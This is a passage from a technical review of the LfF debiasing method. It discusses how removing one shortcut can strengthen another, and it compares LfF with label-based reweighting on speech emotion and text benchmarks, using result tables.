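The first reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper pointed out that every experiment seemed to involve a single pair of attributes, and asked how LfF would handle several biases. Simple arithmetic suggests that it could reduce one bias and leave another in place. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images of two kinds of car, each kind has a usual background and a usual object beside it. The background is unusual in 5% of the images, and so is the object, independently of the background. If f_B relies on the background, LfF gives more weight to the 500 images with an unusual background, but 475 of these still show the usual object. The reweighting can make the background useless to f_D, while the object still matches the class in 95% of the weighted data.

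f_D may then rely on the object more than an ordinary network would. This hurts images with the usual background and an unusual object, which the ordinary network classified correctly by their background. An f_B that used both shortcuts would avoid this in principle, but only 25 images conflict with both, and f_D could easily memorise them.

According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li and colleagues showed that mitigating one shortcut increases a model's dependence on others, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. The survey also describes the problem as even harder when the shortcuts are unknown, which is the situation LfF is meant for.

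*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses the effect for methods that edit images, for example by replacing the background, instead of weighting them. In a simplified linear model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern. The finding that worst-group accuracy does not fall may not carry over to LfF, because it applies to edits that remove a shortcut and leave the label valid, whereas LfF's weights also change how much the network learns from everything else in the image.

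Detecting the effect requires measuring accuracy separately for each combination of target and shortcuts, which gives eight groups in the car example, because the average over all groups can rise while one group gets worse. This only works for known shortcuts, so f_D's remaining errors are also worth examining for a common feature, as with an ordinary network.

### Speech and text

Most of the evidence in this section comes from researchers who proposed a competing method or an addition to LfF, so they had less reason to tune LfF carefully. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) had less stake in how LfF performed. Their paper, *EMO-Debias*, compares 13 methods for recognising emotions in speech, and the only one they proposed uses gender labels, so it does not compete directly with LfF.

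Lin and colleagues used MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast recordings, and CREMA-D, in which actors speak set sentences. In the training data, they made one gender 20 times as common as the other for each emotion. In MSP-Podcast, for example, angry speakers were mostly men and sad speakers mostly women. Each classifier was a small network on top of a frozen speech model, either WavLM or XLSR. They adapted LfF to recordings with several emotions by weighting each emotion's GCE by the share of listeners who heard that emotion.

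The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in the share of true cases the classifier detects, combined over all emotions. Macro-F1 measures how well the classifier recognises the emotions, weighting each equally. "Reweighted" means ordinary training with sample weights based on the gender labels.

| Data and speech model | Gap: ordinary | Gap: LfF | Gap: reweighted | F1: ordinary | F1: LfF | F1: reweighted |
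|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast, WavLM | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| MSP-Podcast, XLSR | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| CREMA-D, WavLM | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CREMA-D, XLSR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Reweighting with gender labels narrows the gap by 0.11 in every row. LfF narrows it by 0.04 in one row and by 0.01 or nothing in the others. F1 never falls by more than 0.02 with LfF, while reweighting lowers it by 0.05 or 0.06 on MSP-Podcast. Lin and colleagues count LfF among the most robust methods because it improves fairness with almost no loss of performance. That assessment is generous, because several of the fairness measures are identical to those of ordinary training at the two decimals they report.

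The effect may be small because a speaker's gender only narrows the eight emotions in MSP-Podcast to about four. This violates Nam and colleagues' first condition, that the bias attribute leave almost no uncertainty about the label. An f_B that used only gender would make uncertain predictions for nearly every recording, and the scores of aligned and conflicting samples would be close together. Clark and colleagues' simple reweighting failed for the same reason in their synthetic language test.

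For text, Kuang and colleagues tested JTT instead of LfF, so their results are only indirect evidence about LfF. On CivilComments, where a classifier must sort online comments into toxic and harmless, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 50.87% with ordinary training to 59.49%. On MultiNLI, JTT lowered it from 76.41% to 73.02%. Adding DiD, which shuffles the words for the biased network, raised JTT's worst-group accuracy to 65.90% on CivilComments and 75.73% on MultiNLI, the latter still slightly below ordinary training.
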